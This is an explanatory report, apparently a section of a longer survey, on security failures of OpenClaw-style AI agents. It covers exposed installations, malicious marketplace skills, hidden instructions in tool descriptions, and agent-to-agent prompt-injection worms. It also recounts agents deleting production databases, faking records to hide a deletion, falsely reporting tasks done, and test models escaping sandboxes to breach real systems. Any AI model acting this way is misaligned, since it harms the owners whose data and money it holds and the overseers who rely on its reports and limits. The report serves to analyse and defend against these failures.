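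Some totals include installations that have since disappeared. Bitsight counted every installation it saw over 13 days, while people were constantly starting and abandoning experiments. SecurityScorecard's number tripled within days, and Constantinescu describes a sharp jump from figures reported on the same day. People are unlikely to have installed that many new copies so quickly, so much of the jump probably came from the scan finding existing installations. The number of installations can also exceed the number of machines. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses.

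The biggest uncertainty is what "exposed" means. Most of the installations that Censys found still required a secret token, so a stranger could reach the agent's login page but not necessarily command it. That is some protection, though Cruz found that the software accepted a single letter as a password, and versions from before the final name change could run with no password at all.

It is hard to say whether exposure has fallen. CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's February figure with Censys' March figure, finds a drop of about 53%, and partly credits public warnings. But Censys' own count almost tripled between January and March. Censys had changed its search by March, which complicates both comparisons. Li and colleagues cite reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations in late March, about eight times what Censys found at nearly the same time. That many installations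 cannot have appeared or vanished within days, so most of the difference must come from how each source defined and counted them.

More recent reports suggest that internet exposure remains a problem. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that AI-related infrastructure open to the internet had grown by 63% in nine months. An AI-generated summary of that article, published by ClawBeat (2026) under the same title, puts the number of exposed OpenClaw control panels at more than 54,000. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) found that disclosures and hacking campaigns had done little to reduce the amount of important infrastructure online.

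### Why owners expose their agents

OpenClaw's standard installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Cruz describes owners who want to reach the agent from anywhere, often after watching an online tutorial, so they rent a cheap server and try to open the control panel to the internet. The software blocks the first attempt and recommends a private network, but many people find that too much trouble and look for a way to turn the check off. The shop owner has less reason to do this because she gives her agent orders through a chat app and can leave the control panel closed.

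The project and its critics disagree about how much of this is the owner's fault. SecurityScorecard said that the program accepted outside connections by default. The community review says this is true only of the version packaged for Docker, a system for running programs in containers, and that the current program will not start with outside connections unless the owner has set a password or token. It accepts, however, that 78% of the installations SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the program's two older names, and that those versions lacked both the stricter login check and the fixes for known flaws.

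Scans also miss part of the problem. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) notes that searches of the public internet may overlook servers behind firewalls or on private networks. According to CyberDesserts, an agent that vanished from the counts because its owner closed the port still has all its permissions and may share a machine with a company database. It may also store the owner's passwords in plain text. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw stored keys and login tokens in unencrypted files, protected only by the computer's usual file permissions. Any program running under the owner's login could read them.

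### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Skills carry the same danger as any software from a stranger. When ClawHub opened, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there. On 3 February, Fortune (2026) reported that the research group OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days of one another, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers.

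A few days later, according to Li and colleagues, the company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had audited, about 12%, were malicious. Later reports raised the total to 1,184 as the investigation widened. Most of the harm came from a campaign called ClawHavoc, whose main method would have worked without any AI. Its skills showed owners fake error messages that persuaded them to install a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Another skill posed as a weather assistant and stole the owner's access keys.

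The total rose from 341 to 1,184 while ClawHub was growing quickly and investigators were searching more of it, and it includes skills that the marketplace has since removed. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the marketplace became three times as dangerous. Dividing 1,184 by the number of skills available on a later date would also give a meaningless percentage, because the removed skills would be counted only in the first number.

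Auditors also disagree about what makes a skill malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, found only 49 (about 2%) likely to be malicious. One of these collected full credit card details and made purchases on its own, and an auditor has to decide whether that is theft or a recklessly designed shopping tool. Some larger figures count vulnerable skills, which may come from honest authors who made mistakes. For example, *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability.

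The problem continued after the first wave of publicity. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported more malicious skills in late June, including two that stole information from Mac computers. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of skills nearly doubled between March and July, while users left little feedback to guide others. Tens of thousands of skills appeared able to run shell commands and use the network.

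The same study tested automatic scanners on this material. On a reference set that the researchers had assessed, the best scanner caught about 61% of the skills it should have caught, and the worst caught about 22%. Combining the scanners by majority vote was also unreliable.

### Why a skill is harder to check than a phone app

A phone's operating system limits what an app can do. An app needs the owner's permission to read their contacts, and it normally can't open another app's files. A reviewer can run the app, see what it connects to and compare that with what it is supposed to do. Neither the limits nor the review is perfect, but the reviewer is examining code, and the phone will enforce the limits after the review.

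Wang, Ba and colleagues divide a skill into a description that helps the agent decide when to use it, instructions in ordinary language, and supporting material such as scripts and reference documents. A scanner can search the scripts for known malware, but the instructions can cause harm without containing any code, because the agent will carry them out with tools it already has. MITRE likewise describes a skill that can get the system to compromise its own security without having to break it.

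Suppose the shop owner installs a bookkeeping skill with instructions for the agent to send a copy of her customer list to an outside address every month. This is a useful backup if the address belongs to her accountant, but theft if it belongs to the skill's publisher. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer who doesn't know her accountant's address cannot tell them apart. The reviewer cannot rely on a trial run either, since another model, or the same model with different notes in its memory, may follow the instructions differently. Because skills inherit the agent's full privileges, her laptop has nothing like the phone's permission system to stop the transfer.

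Tools connected through MCP create the same difficulty even when the owner installs no skill. Each outside service supplies a description of its tools, and the runtime adds it to the model's context to guide its use of them. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that hid instructions in the description of an apparently harmless tool. A coding assistant that read them opened private files on the user's computer and passed on their contents. The user saw only a simplified version of what the model received. A service can also change its descriptions after the owner has approved it, so checking them once is not enough.

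Many MCP servers also have conventional security flaws. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf with limited permission. It also found 687 tools that could run shell commands with no access control. About 42% of the servers disappeared between two rounds of testing about three days apart, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. Requiring a login is a known fix for this ordinary failure, but it would not have helped against the misleading description, which came from a service the user had chosen to connect.

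### Where the familiar categories stop fitting

Akhond and colleagues regard four of their eight groups (secrets, network, resources and monitoring) as conventional lapses with established remedies, but they do not conclude from their figures that agents need only ordinary care. Those four groups make up 93 of the 521 instances, or about 18%. Access, injection and execution make up about 64%, and Akhond and colleagues call these more "structural to the agent execution model". Exposure accounts for the rest, and they see it largely as a consequence of the other failures.

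On that reading, familiar remedies would fully resolve less than a fifth of the reported weaknesses, which is probably too pessimistic. The access group includes open control panels and weak passwords, which administrators have known how to fix for decades, but also agents that used real permissions in ways their owners did not intend. Because both have the same label, we can't tell from the group's size how much of the problem is new.

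The label "improper access control" does not fully explain why the agent sent unwanted messages on Discord and Instagram. The term normally means that a program failed to check whether a user had permission, but the agent may have had valid access to the accounts. The fault could lie in a missing check, a skill, an old note in the agent's memory or the model's interpretation of a request, and each would need a different repair.

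The researchers therefore describe six ways in which ordinary weaknesses change when they occur in an agent. The agent may treat outside content as guidance. It may use a tool far more powerful than the request requires. It may reveal private information from its files or memory in an answer, and a skill may gain the agent's authority just by being installed. An agent that is always on can repeat an expensive mistake for hours, and if records are poor, the owner may never find out why the agent acted.

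A reconstruction with dummy passwords illustrates how private information moves. A user asks the agent to find out why a software project isn't working. The agent opens the project's settings files, as a human programmer would, and the passwords in them enter the model's context and can then appear in its answer. The catalogue's label for this, exposure of sensitive information, is accurate. But the usual remedy of keeping unauthorised users away from the file would not prevent this leak, because the user asked for help and the agent had permission to read the file. Preventing it would require keeping the passwords elsewhere or controlling what the agent may do with a file after opening it.

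Memory makes such failures harder to trace. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web content, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no expiry date.

A new cause doesn't always require a new remedy, however. One Reddit user reported that an agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. The behaviour is typical of agents, but a simple spending limit would have stopped it. Isolation can work the same way. An agent that cannot reach the customer database cannot leak it, whether the threat is a thief, a bad skill or the model's own mistake. This is the strongest answer defenders of the ordinary-failure view can give, and it explains why limiting access was the most common advice in the Reddit discussions.

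It works less well for access the agent needs. The shop owner can keep her gateway closed, install every update, choose a long password and write her own skills. Her agent still has to read invoices and pay them, and none of these precautions would stop it from paying a forged one.

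## The view that the agent itself may do the harm

A shop owner who closes her gateway, checks her agent's skills and filters out every hostile email has still given the agent access to her business. Some security specialists therefore compare the agent to an employee with keys to the business, who can do damage even if no thief is involved. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) argue in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that the most dangerous incidents come from agents that keep going to finish a task without regard to what the organisation has authorised or what harm a mistake would do.

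Many firms already think in these terms. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. Most of their companies put agents in the same category as staff and contractors. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the research firm EMA found about two thirds of enterprises had seen agents go beyond their intended scope. That figure doesn't measure harm, since an agent can go beyond its scope just by opening an unnecessary file.

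### Misreading, obedience and overreach

An agent can do harm without an attacker for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

- **Misreading.** The shop owner asks her agent to clear out old invoices, and it deletes unpaid ones. A clearer request might have prevented this, and a way to undo the deletion would repair it.
- **Obedience to the wrong person.** A supplier's bookkeeper asks the agent for the customer list, perhaps with no bad intent, and the agent sends it. The agent understood the request but should have checked whether the bookkeeper was entitled to the list.
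- **Overreach.** The owner asks the agent to match payments to orders. The bank statement is missing, so the agent finds her saved password in another file and logs in to the bank. It understood the right person correctly, but used means that she had not authorised.

An agent can overreach without having aims of its own. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, describes research by UC Riverside, Microsoft, Nvidia and others on agents that operate desktop computers. The agents often pursued a task regardless of context, and in doing so deleted databases, disabled firewalls and falsified documents.

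### Deleted databases and other losses

The best-known loss of 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April, a coding agent running in the program Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in the company's testing environment. The agent also had access to the live system, which it used to delete the production database and backups in nine seconds.

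Reservations disappeared, and rental businesses could not operate normally. According to Halamish and Tokarev, recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere, so some recent data was permanently lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. The figures may differ because a service can restart before all its data is restored.

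The accounts also differ on the cause. The OECD summary cites a misinterpreted task, while Halamish and Tokarev describe an agent that met an obstacle and acted on its own to get past it. An owner who accepts the first account would write clearer instructions, and one who accepts the second would restrict what the agent can do when it gets stuck.

Halamish and Tokarev describe several other cases:

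| Case | Access the agent had | What it did | Loss | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Part of a production environment | Deleted and recreated it while troubleshooting | An outage in cost-analysis systems | Service returned after about 13 hours |
| A cryptocurrency trader | Trading accounts | Moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, when asked only to close one position | Control over where the money was | None |
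| A Windows user | The computer's main drive | Deleted large parts of it during 40 unattended minutes | Programs, user profiles and project files | None |

The trader's and the Windows user's cases rest on individual users' GitHub complaints, without independent confirmation. Both accounts are plausible, but a user may not know everything that happened on the machine.

Instructions alone are weak protection against harm by an agent. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) recounts a case from July 2025 in which someone told a coding agent not to touch the live system. The agent deleted a live database anyway, then tried to generate fake records that would have hidden the deletion. The instruction was only text in the agent's context, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

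### A vendor's count of 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data-security company that launched a product for this problem in August. They found 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed organisations directly, with no outside attacker. They started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, the security press and discussion forums. They used Claude to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including the 188.

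The published breakdown doesn't match either total. It lists 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which add up to 218. The categories may overlap, but the article doesn't say so. It also mentions three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000 each time. These could be one story retold by different people, though three identical bills are possible.

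Some of the cases have little to do with agents that people run on their own accounts. They include robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a Sears customer-service system that exposed records through a publicly accessible database. The Sears case looks like an ordinary security failure in a system that included a chatbot.

The count is still useful as a list of things that have gone wrong. Its largest specific group is 65 cases of agents, mostly coding agents, deleting data and code. The count cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they finished without trouble. It also shows incidents rising sharply from December 2025, after only 27 in the previous eleven months, but coding agents were spreading quickly at the time, so accidents could have risen even if each agent was becoming safer. The harmful incidents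 that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, most of which involved no attacker, also come from public reports and cannot be used to calculate a rate.

### Two weeks with live OpenClaw agents

Incident reports rarely include a full record of what people asked the agent to do. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Agents of Chaos* by setting up OpenClaw agents themselves and recording what happened. They gave each agent its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four of the six main agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any shell command and rewrite their own operating instructions.

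Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail. In many of the cases, an agent obeyed someone who did not own it. In one such case, a researcher claimed to be short of time and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. It gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

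In another test, the researchers planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of a fictional owner. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When the same person asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with all the private details. It had responded to how sensitive the request sounded rather than to what the email contained.

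An agent called Ash caused a loss while trying to protect a secret. A researcher who was not its owner had emailed it a fictional password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. After repeated requests and a final confirmation from the researcher, it wiped its local email setup. Its owner had to reinstall the setup by hand, and the original installation had taken a long time. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

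The false report matters as much as the deletion. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished. An owner who is told a task is done has no reason to check, so a small failure can go unnoticed for weeks.

The agents also resisted some requests, refusing to help fake the sender of an email, rejecting one attempt at manipulation and declining to tamper with certain data directly. They did not often start projects on their own. Most of their actions began with a human message, and even an agent instructed to act independently kept asking for guidance. The study is therefore better evidence about agents obeying people than about agents exceeding their instructions.

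Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures can occur, not how often they do. Their participants were looking for faults, and the agents had looser permissions than a cautious owner would allow. But the researchers also judged that the agents could carry out tasks such as sending mail, yet could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to the owner. In this they differ from an employee, since a new bookkeeper who could not delete one email would probably ask before removing the whole mail program.

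### What models reached during tests in 2026

The most serious known cases of overreach happened in tests by AI companies. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff had seen early signs in May, and after an alert in June they decided to let the test continue.

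Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and the model obtained a security company's credentials. The third involved a company's internet-facing application.

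Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The search did not cover tests run by the UK AI Security Institute. In those tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar disclosures about models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

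Anthropic regards its three July incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values. Its prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake made this false. Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. The operational explanation fits the start of each incident better than the end. In all four runs of the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as a real system in its written reasoning but carried on. A newer research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion, though Anthropic warns against drawing a trend from three isolated cases.

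Both companies changed how they test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stricter isolation and automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside organisations to use hardened sandboxes when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

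### How far the tests apply to a shop

The July incidents provide almost no evidence of how often an office agent will overreach. The models in those tests had instructions to attack something and ran without the protections that come with released products, while the shop owner asks her agent to pay suppliers. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

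They are more informative about what can lead an agent to do harm. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other when looking for help. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken tools. Office work has impossible tasks too, such as balancing accounts when a supplier has sent the wrong statement. The shop owner's agent could do harm without breaking out of anything, because it already has access to her mail, files and bank account.

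She also can't count on the hundredfold reduction, because OpenAI measured it with ChatGPT's own instructions and surrounding software, whereas OpenClaw supplies different ones and lets her choose the model. There is also some evidence that doesn't come from hacking tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and paused access to the model.

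### Temptation in a weakened sandbox

A test with ordinary tasks is more relevant to her. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives models routine work in a deliberately weak sandbox, with something outside it that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did.

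These rates do not measure how often an agent will overreach in ordinary office work, because every scenario in the test contained a temptation and most office tasks do not. Newer models may also overreach less. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

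That improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Mythos 5.2 often detects that it is in a test. In 43% of transcripts from a separate set of audits, Anthropic's analysis linked this detection to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its score will overstate how carefully it behaves in a shop.

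O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96% with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. An owner can similarly give the agent a list of the accounts and files that a task does not involve, although the July 2025 deletion suggests that an agent may ignore such a list.

### Whether these are just permission failures

Critics of the employee comparison reply that any careless program with the same access could have caused most of this damage. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes experts who see the erasure of PocketOS's database as a problem of identity security, which concerns who or what holds which credentials. PocketOS could have prevented most of the loss by giving the agent credentials that worked only in the testing environment and keeping recent backups out of its reach.

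The reply also applies to much of the obedience problem, and none of its remedies requires a better model. If the software had checked who was asking before letting the agent open the owner's mail, the researcher with the urgent deadline would have received nothing, however persuasive he was.

Limiting an agent's permissions helps less when the agent could do harm with the access it needs for its job. The Coalition for Secure AI separates failures of containment, in which an agent gains access it should not have, from failures of authority. Its example of a failure of authority is a gym-booking agent that used its legitimate access to cancel a reservation it should have left alone. An agent that manages bookings has to be able to cancel them. The owner could require the agent to get her approval for each cancellation, but that would leave her with some of the work she had delegated.

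An agent is also harder to test than a careless script. A script that deletes the wrong files will usually do so again under the same conditions, so a programmer can find the fault by running it on copies. An agent chooses its steps again on each run, and it can combine permissions that the owner granted for unrelated reasons. The shop owner might let it read her files to find invoices and use the web to compare prices, without noticing that together these permissions let it log in to any site whose password is saved in her files.

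The agent's permissions still limit how much she can lose. If it can pay out only £500 a day, a misunderstanding cannot empty her account overnight. But the agent can still pay £500 to the wrong supplier and report that it has settled the bill.

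## The view that the main danger comes from many agents and from their effects on outsiders

A shop can limit its losses by capping its agent's payments at £500 a day. But if 10,000 shops set the same limit and all their agents receive the same false bank details, a thief can collect £5 million in a day, even though no owner loses more than she had decided to risk. Some researchers think the most serious harms from agents will look like this, and that a threat model limited to one owner will miss them. A model that covers only the shop owner's money, files and reputation leaves out harm to a supplier whose agent picks up a hostile instruction from hers, or to a stranger whose computer somebody attacks with an agent.

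Such harms can arise in three ways. A compromised agent can compromise others that read its output, agents built from the same parts can fail together, and an operator can deliberately use an agent to harm other people. None of this requires agents to be conscious or to form a shared mind, and computer worms have spread around the world without either.

### Research on groups of agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out the general case for this view in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people. They argue that developers test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will soon have to deal with each other. A system that works as intended on its own can still contribute to serious harm across a network. They thought researchers had neglected the problem partly because groups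 of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025, and partly because nobody yet knew how to make even one agent safe.

Their report divides failures according to the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two agents in one shop both pay the same invoice. In conflict, agents with different goals miss a deal that would have benefited both sides. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for instance by keeping prices high in rival shops. Each shop owner might be pleased with a colluding agent because only her customers lose, so making every agent faithful to its owner would not be enough to prevent this harm.

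Some of these failures happen without an attacker. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly, but by the eighth rewrite it answered fewer than 60% correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of only about five percentage points per rewrite, so a person checking one step might have found little wrong.

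The report also considers whether groups of agents could develop goals or abilities, as shown in the group's behavior, that no single member has. Hammond and colleagues note that, for other risks, the agents' objectives matter less than their incompetence or weaknesses. One such risk is a compromise spreading from one agent to another.

### How a compromise passes from agent to agent

An agent that follows a stranger's instruction may repeat it in its own output, where another agent can read it on a machine the stranger never contacted. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a test email assistant in 2023, and later studies measured how far such instructions could spread.

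In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated office applications in which one agent read an outside document and others worked on its output. Hostile text that copied itself could reach agents that had never received the document. When agents received only part of the earlier conversation, self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often, but text that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the study, followed the hostile text less often than GPT-3.5 did, but when it followed the text, it carried out the attack more accurately.

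They also built a simulated town in which agents talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. In a town of ten, the text reached everyone by turn 4.7 on average. In a town of 50, it took about 11 turns, little more than twice as long for five times the population. This happened only when the text also manipulated how agents ranked their memories; otherwise, the spread soon died out.

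The number of rounds needed to compromise a network grows slowly with its size because every newly compromised agent helps with the next round. If each one compromises one more agent per round, about 1,000 agents are compromised after ten rounds and about a million after 20. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Gu and others in which compromise spread this way through networks of up to a million agents, starting from a single hostile image.

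These early studies used invented applications, but *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw's March 2026 version on an isolated network, in 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the hostile instruction stayed in the agent's settings, took effect after a restart and then appeared in the agent's messages to others. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5.

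| Route to the next agent | Success across five models | Average length of chain, out of a possible five |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | 51% | 4.1 agents |
| A skill | 82% | 4.8 agents |
| A direct message | 55% | 3.0 agents |

The chains were shorter for direct messages because each agent rephrased the instruction and made it vaguer, while a web page or skill stayed the same however many agents used it. The chain lengths come from the study's default model, MiniMax M2.5, which was also the easiest to compromise, so they probably overstate how far the text would travel among more resistant agents.

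The 63% figure also depends on repeated attempts. The attacking agent had three attempts of up to eight exchanges each, and the average success rate on the first attempt was about 46%. On the other hand, some compromised agents refused to carry out the harmful action but still passed the instruction on. Their owners would have seen no damage and had little reason to investigate.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the publicly available configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had enabled the controls needed to break the cycle. People who publish their settings may not be typical owners, but the default settings did not stop the attack either. An adapted version of the attack succeeded at comparable rates against Hermes Agent, a separately developed program.

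Zhang and colleagues then projected how compromise might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent interacts with five others in each cycle. At a success rate of 84%, the first compromised agent would compromise 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others in one cycle, and at 40% it would compromise two. If owners repaired 5% of the compromised agents in each cycle, about 95% of agents would still be compromised at any one time, even with the most resistant model. If owners repaired half, the share would settle between 37% and 58%, depending on the model.

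These figures come from calculation rather than observation, and they depend heavily on the assumption that every agent has five contacts. Some agents mix with many others, for example on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But an agent that hears only from its owner has no contact with other agents, and one that exchanges a few emails a week with suppliers' agents has very little. If many agents are isolated, the real limit would be lower than 95%. A "cycle" could also last minutes for some agents and weeks for others.

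A different kind of worm can infect machines whose owners have never installed an agent. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that uses an agent to break into an ordinary machine and then starts another agent there. In 15 runs on contained test machines, success varied by target, and on two of the machines roughly a fifth to a third of attempts gained full control. A conventional worm usually relies on a fixed set of flaws, so repairing those flaws stops it, but an agent can look for a different weakness on each machine.

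### When many agents fail together

Agents can also fail together without exchanging messages. Suppose 1,000 shops each run an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail in a typical month, and months with more than 20 failures will come less than once in 500. Suppose instead that the only danger is a fault in one skill that all the shops use, and that the fault has a 1% chance of taking effect in any month. Then all 1,000 agents fail together in about one month in 100, and none fail in the others.

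A third possibility is that the shops divide into five groups of 200, each with its own skill and its own independent 1% risk.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault | Five groups, each with its own fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular shop's agent fails this month | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average failures per month | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least 200 fail in the same month | Practically zero | 1% | About 5% |
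| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same month | Practically zero | 1% | One in 10 billion |

The shop owner's own risk is 1% in all of these cases, so she can't use it to tell them apart. Her bank or insurer would notice the difference, because it might have enough staff to help 20 shops but not 1,000. Variety almost removes the chance of a total failure, but the last column shows that it also makes failures of 200 shops about five times as common as they are with a single shared skill.

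Hammond and colleagues expect agents to share faults because few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so many agents will depend on the same ones. Even models from different companies learn from overlapping data. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that start to behave alike.

The AgentWorm results suggest that using a mix of models protects against some attacks much better than others. Attacks by direct message succeeded in 31% of trials with the most resistant model and 96% with the least resistant, so a mixed group of agents would have slowed the spread. The malicious skill succeeded in 87% to 91% of trials with four of the five models, and in 53% with the other. Changing models would have done little to protect most owners who got their skills from the same marketplace.

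Products that share a framework can differ in how vulnerable they are. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenClaw, 16% against the variant MaxClaw and 55% against another variant, QClaw. But these overall rates don't show how correlated the failures are. Two products that each resist 80% of attacks could fail against the same 20% or against entirely different ones.

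When agents share parts, one fix can also protect many of them. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all its customers by changing its own servers. OpenClaw's developers can write a single fix, but each owner has to install it. Many of the exposed installations SecurityScorecard found in February were still running old versions.

### Operators who turn agents on other people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which an agent's operators were the attackers, whereas most threat models for agents treat the operator as the person to protect. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and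 confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the operators persuaded it to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The operators relied mostly on freely available security tools, so the agent mainly gave them labour and speed.

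The agent often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have become much more capable since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, defeated the institute's best-protected simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

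Anthropic's account is limited as evidence because it comes from one company, does not name the victims, and covers only what the operators did with Claude. An operator may use several models, in which case testing each model alone can be misleading. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and others in which individual models produced deliberately vulnerable code in fewer than 3% of attempts. An attacker who combined a capable, cautious model with a weaker, less restricted one succeeded in 43%.

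The precautions that protect the shop owner also wouldn't restrain a hostile operator, who can choose not to use them. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts because they were using its service, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for a company to close.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

A fair objection is that most of the evidence for agent-to-agent spread comes from simulations in which researchers chose which agents could talk to each other and supplied the first compromised one. Even in such settings, connecting agents does not guarantee spread. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, put three agents based on an older, small model in a group chat and tried to make one reveal a secret. The attempts mostly failed, and in the one case where the agent did reveal it, the other two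 did not repeat it. The researchers ran each test only three to five times, so this is weak evidence that agents resist spread.

Simulations could overstate or understate the danger. Real owners may notice odd messages and reset their agents, which would slow an outbreak. But real attackers can revise a failed message and try again for months, whereas the AgentWorm trials stopped after three attempts.

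There is more field evidence for shared failure. The ClawHavoc campaign placed harmful skills in a marketplace that thousands of owners used, and the flaw that let one malicious link take over a computer affected every unpatched copy of OpenClaw. Neither case demonstrates spread between agents. Owners downloaded the harmful skills from the same marketplace, and removing them from it prevented new downloads. If compromised agents were recruiting others, removing the original source would not stop the spread.

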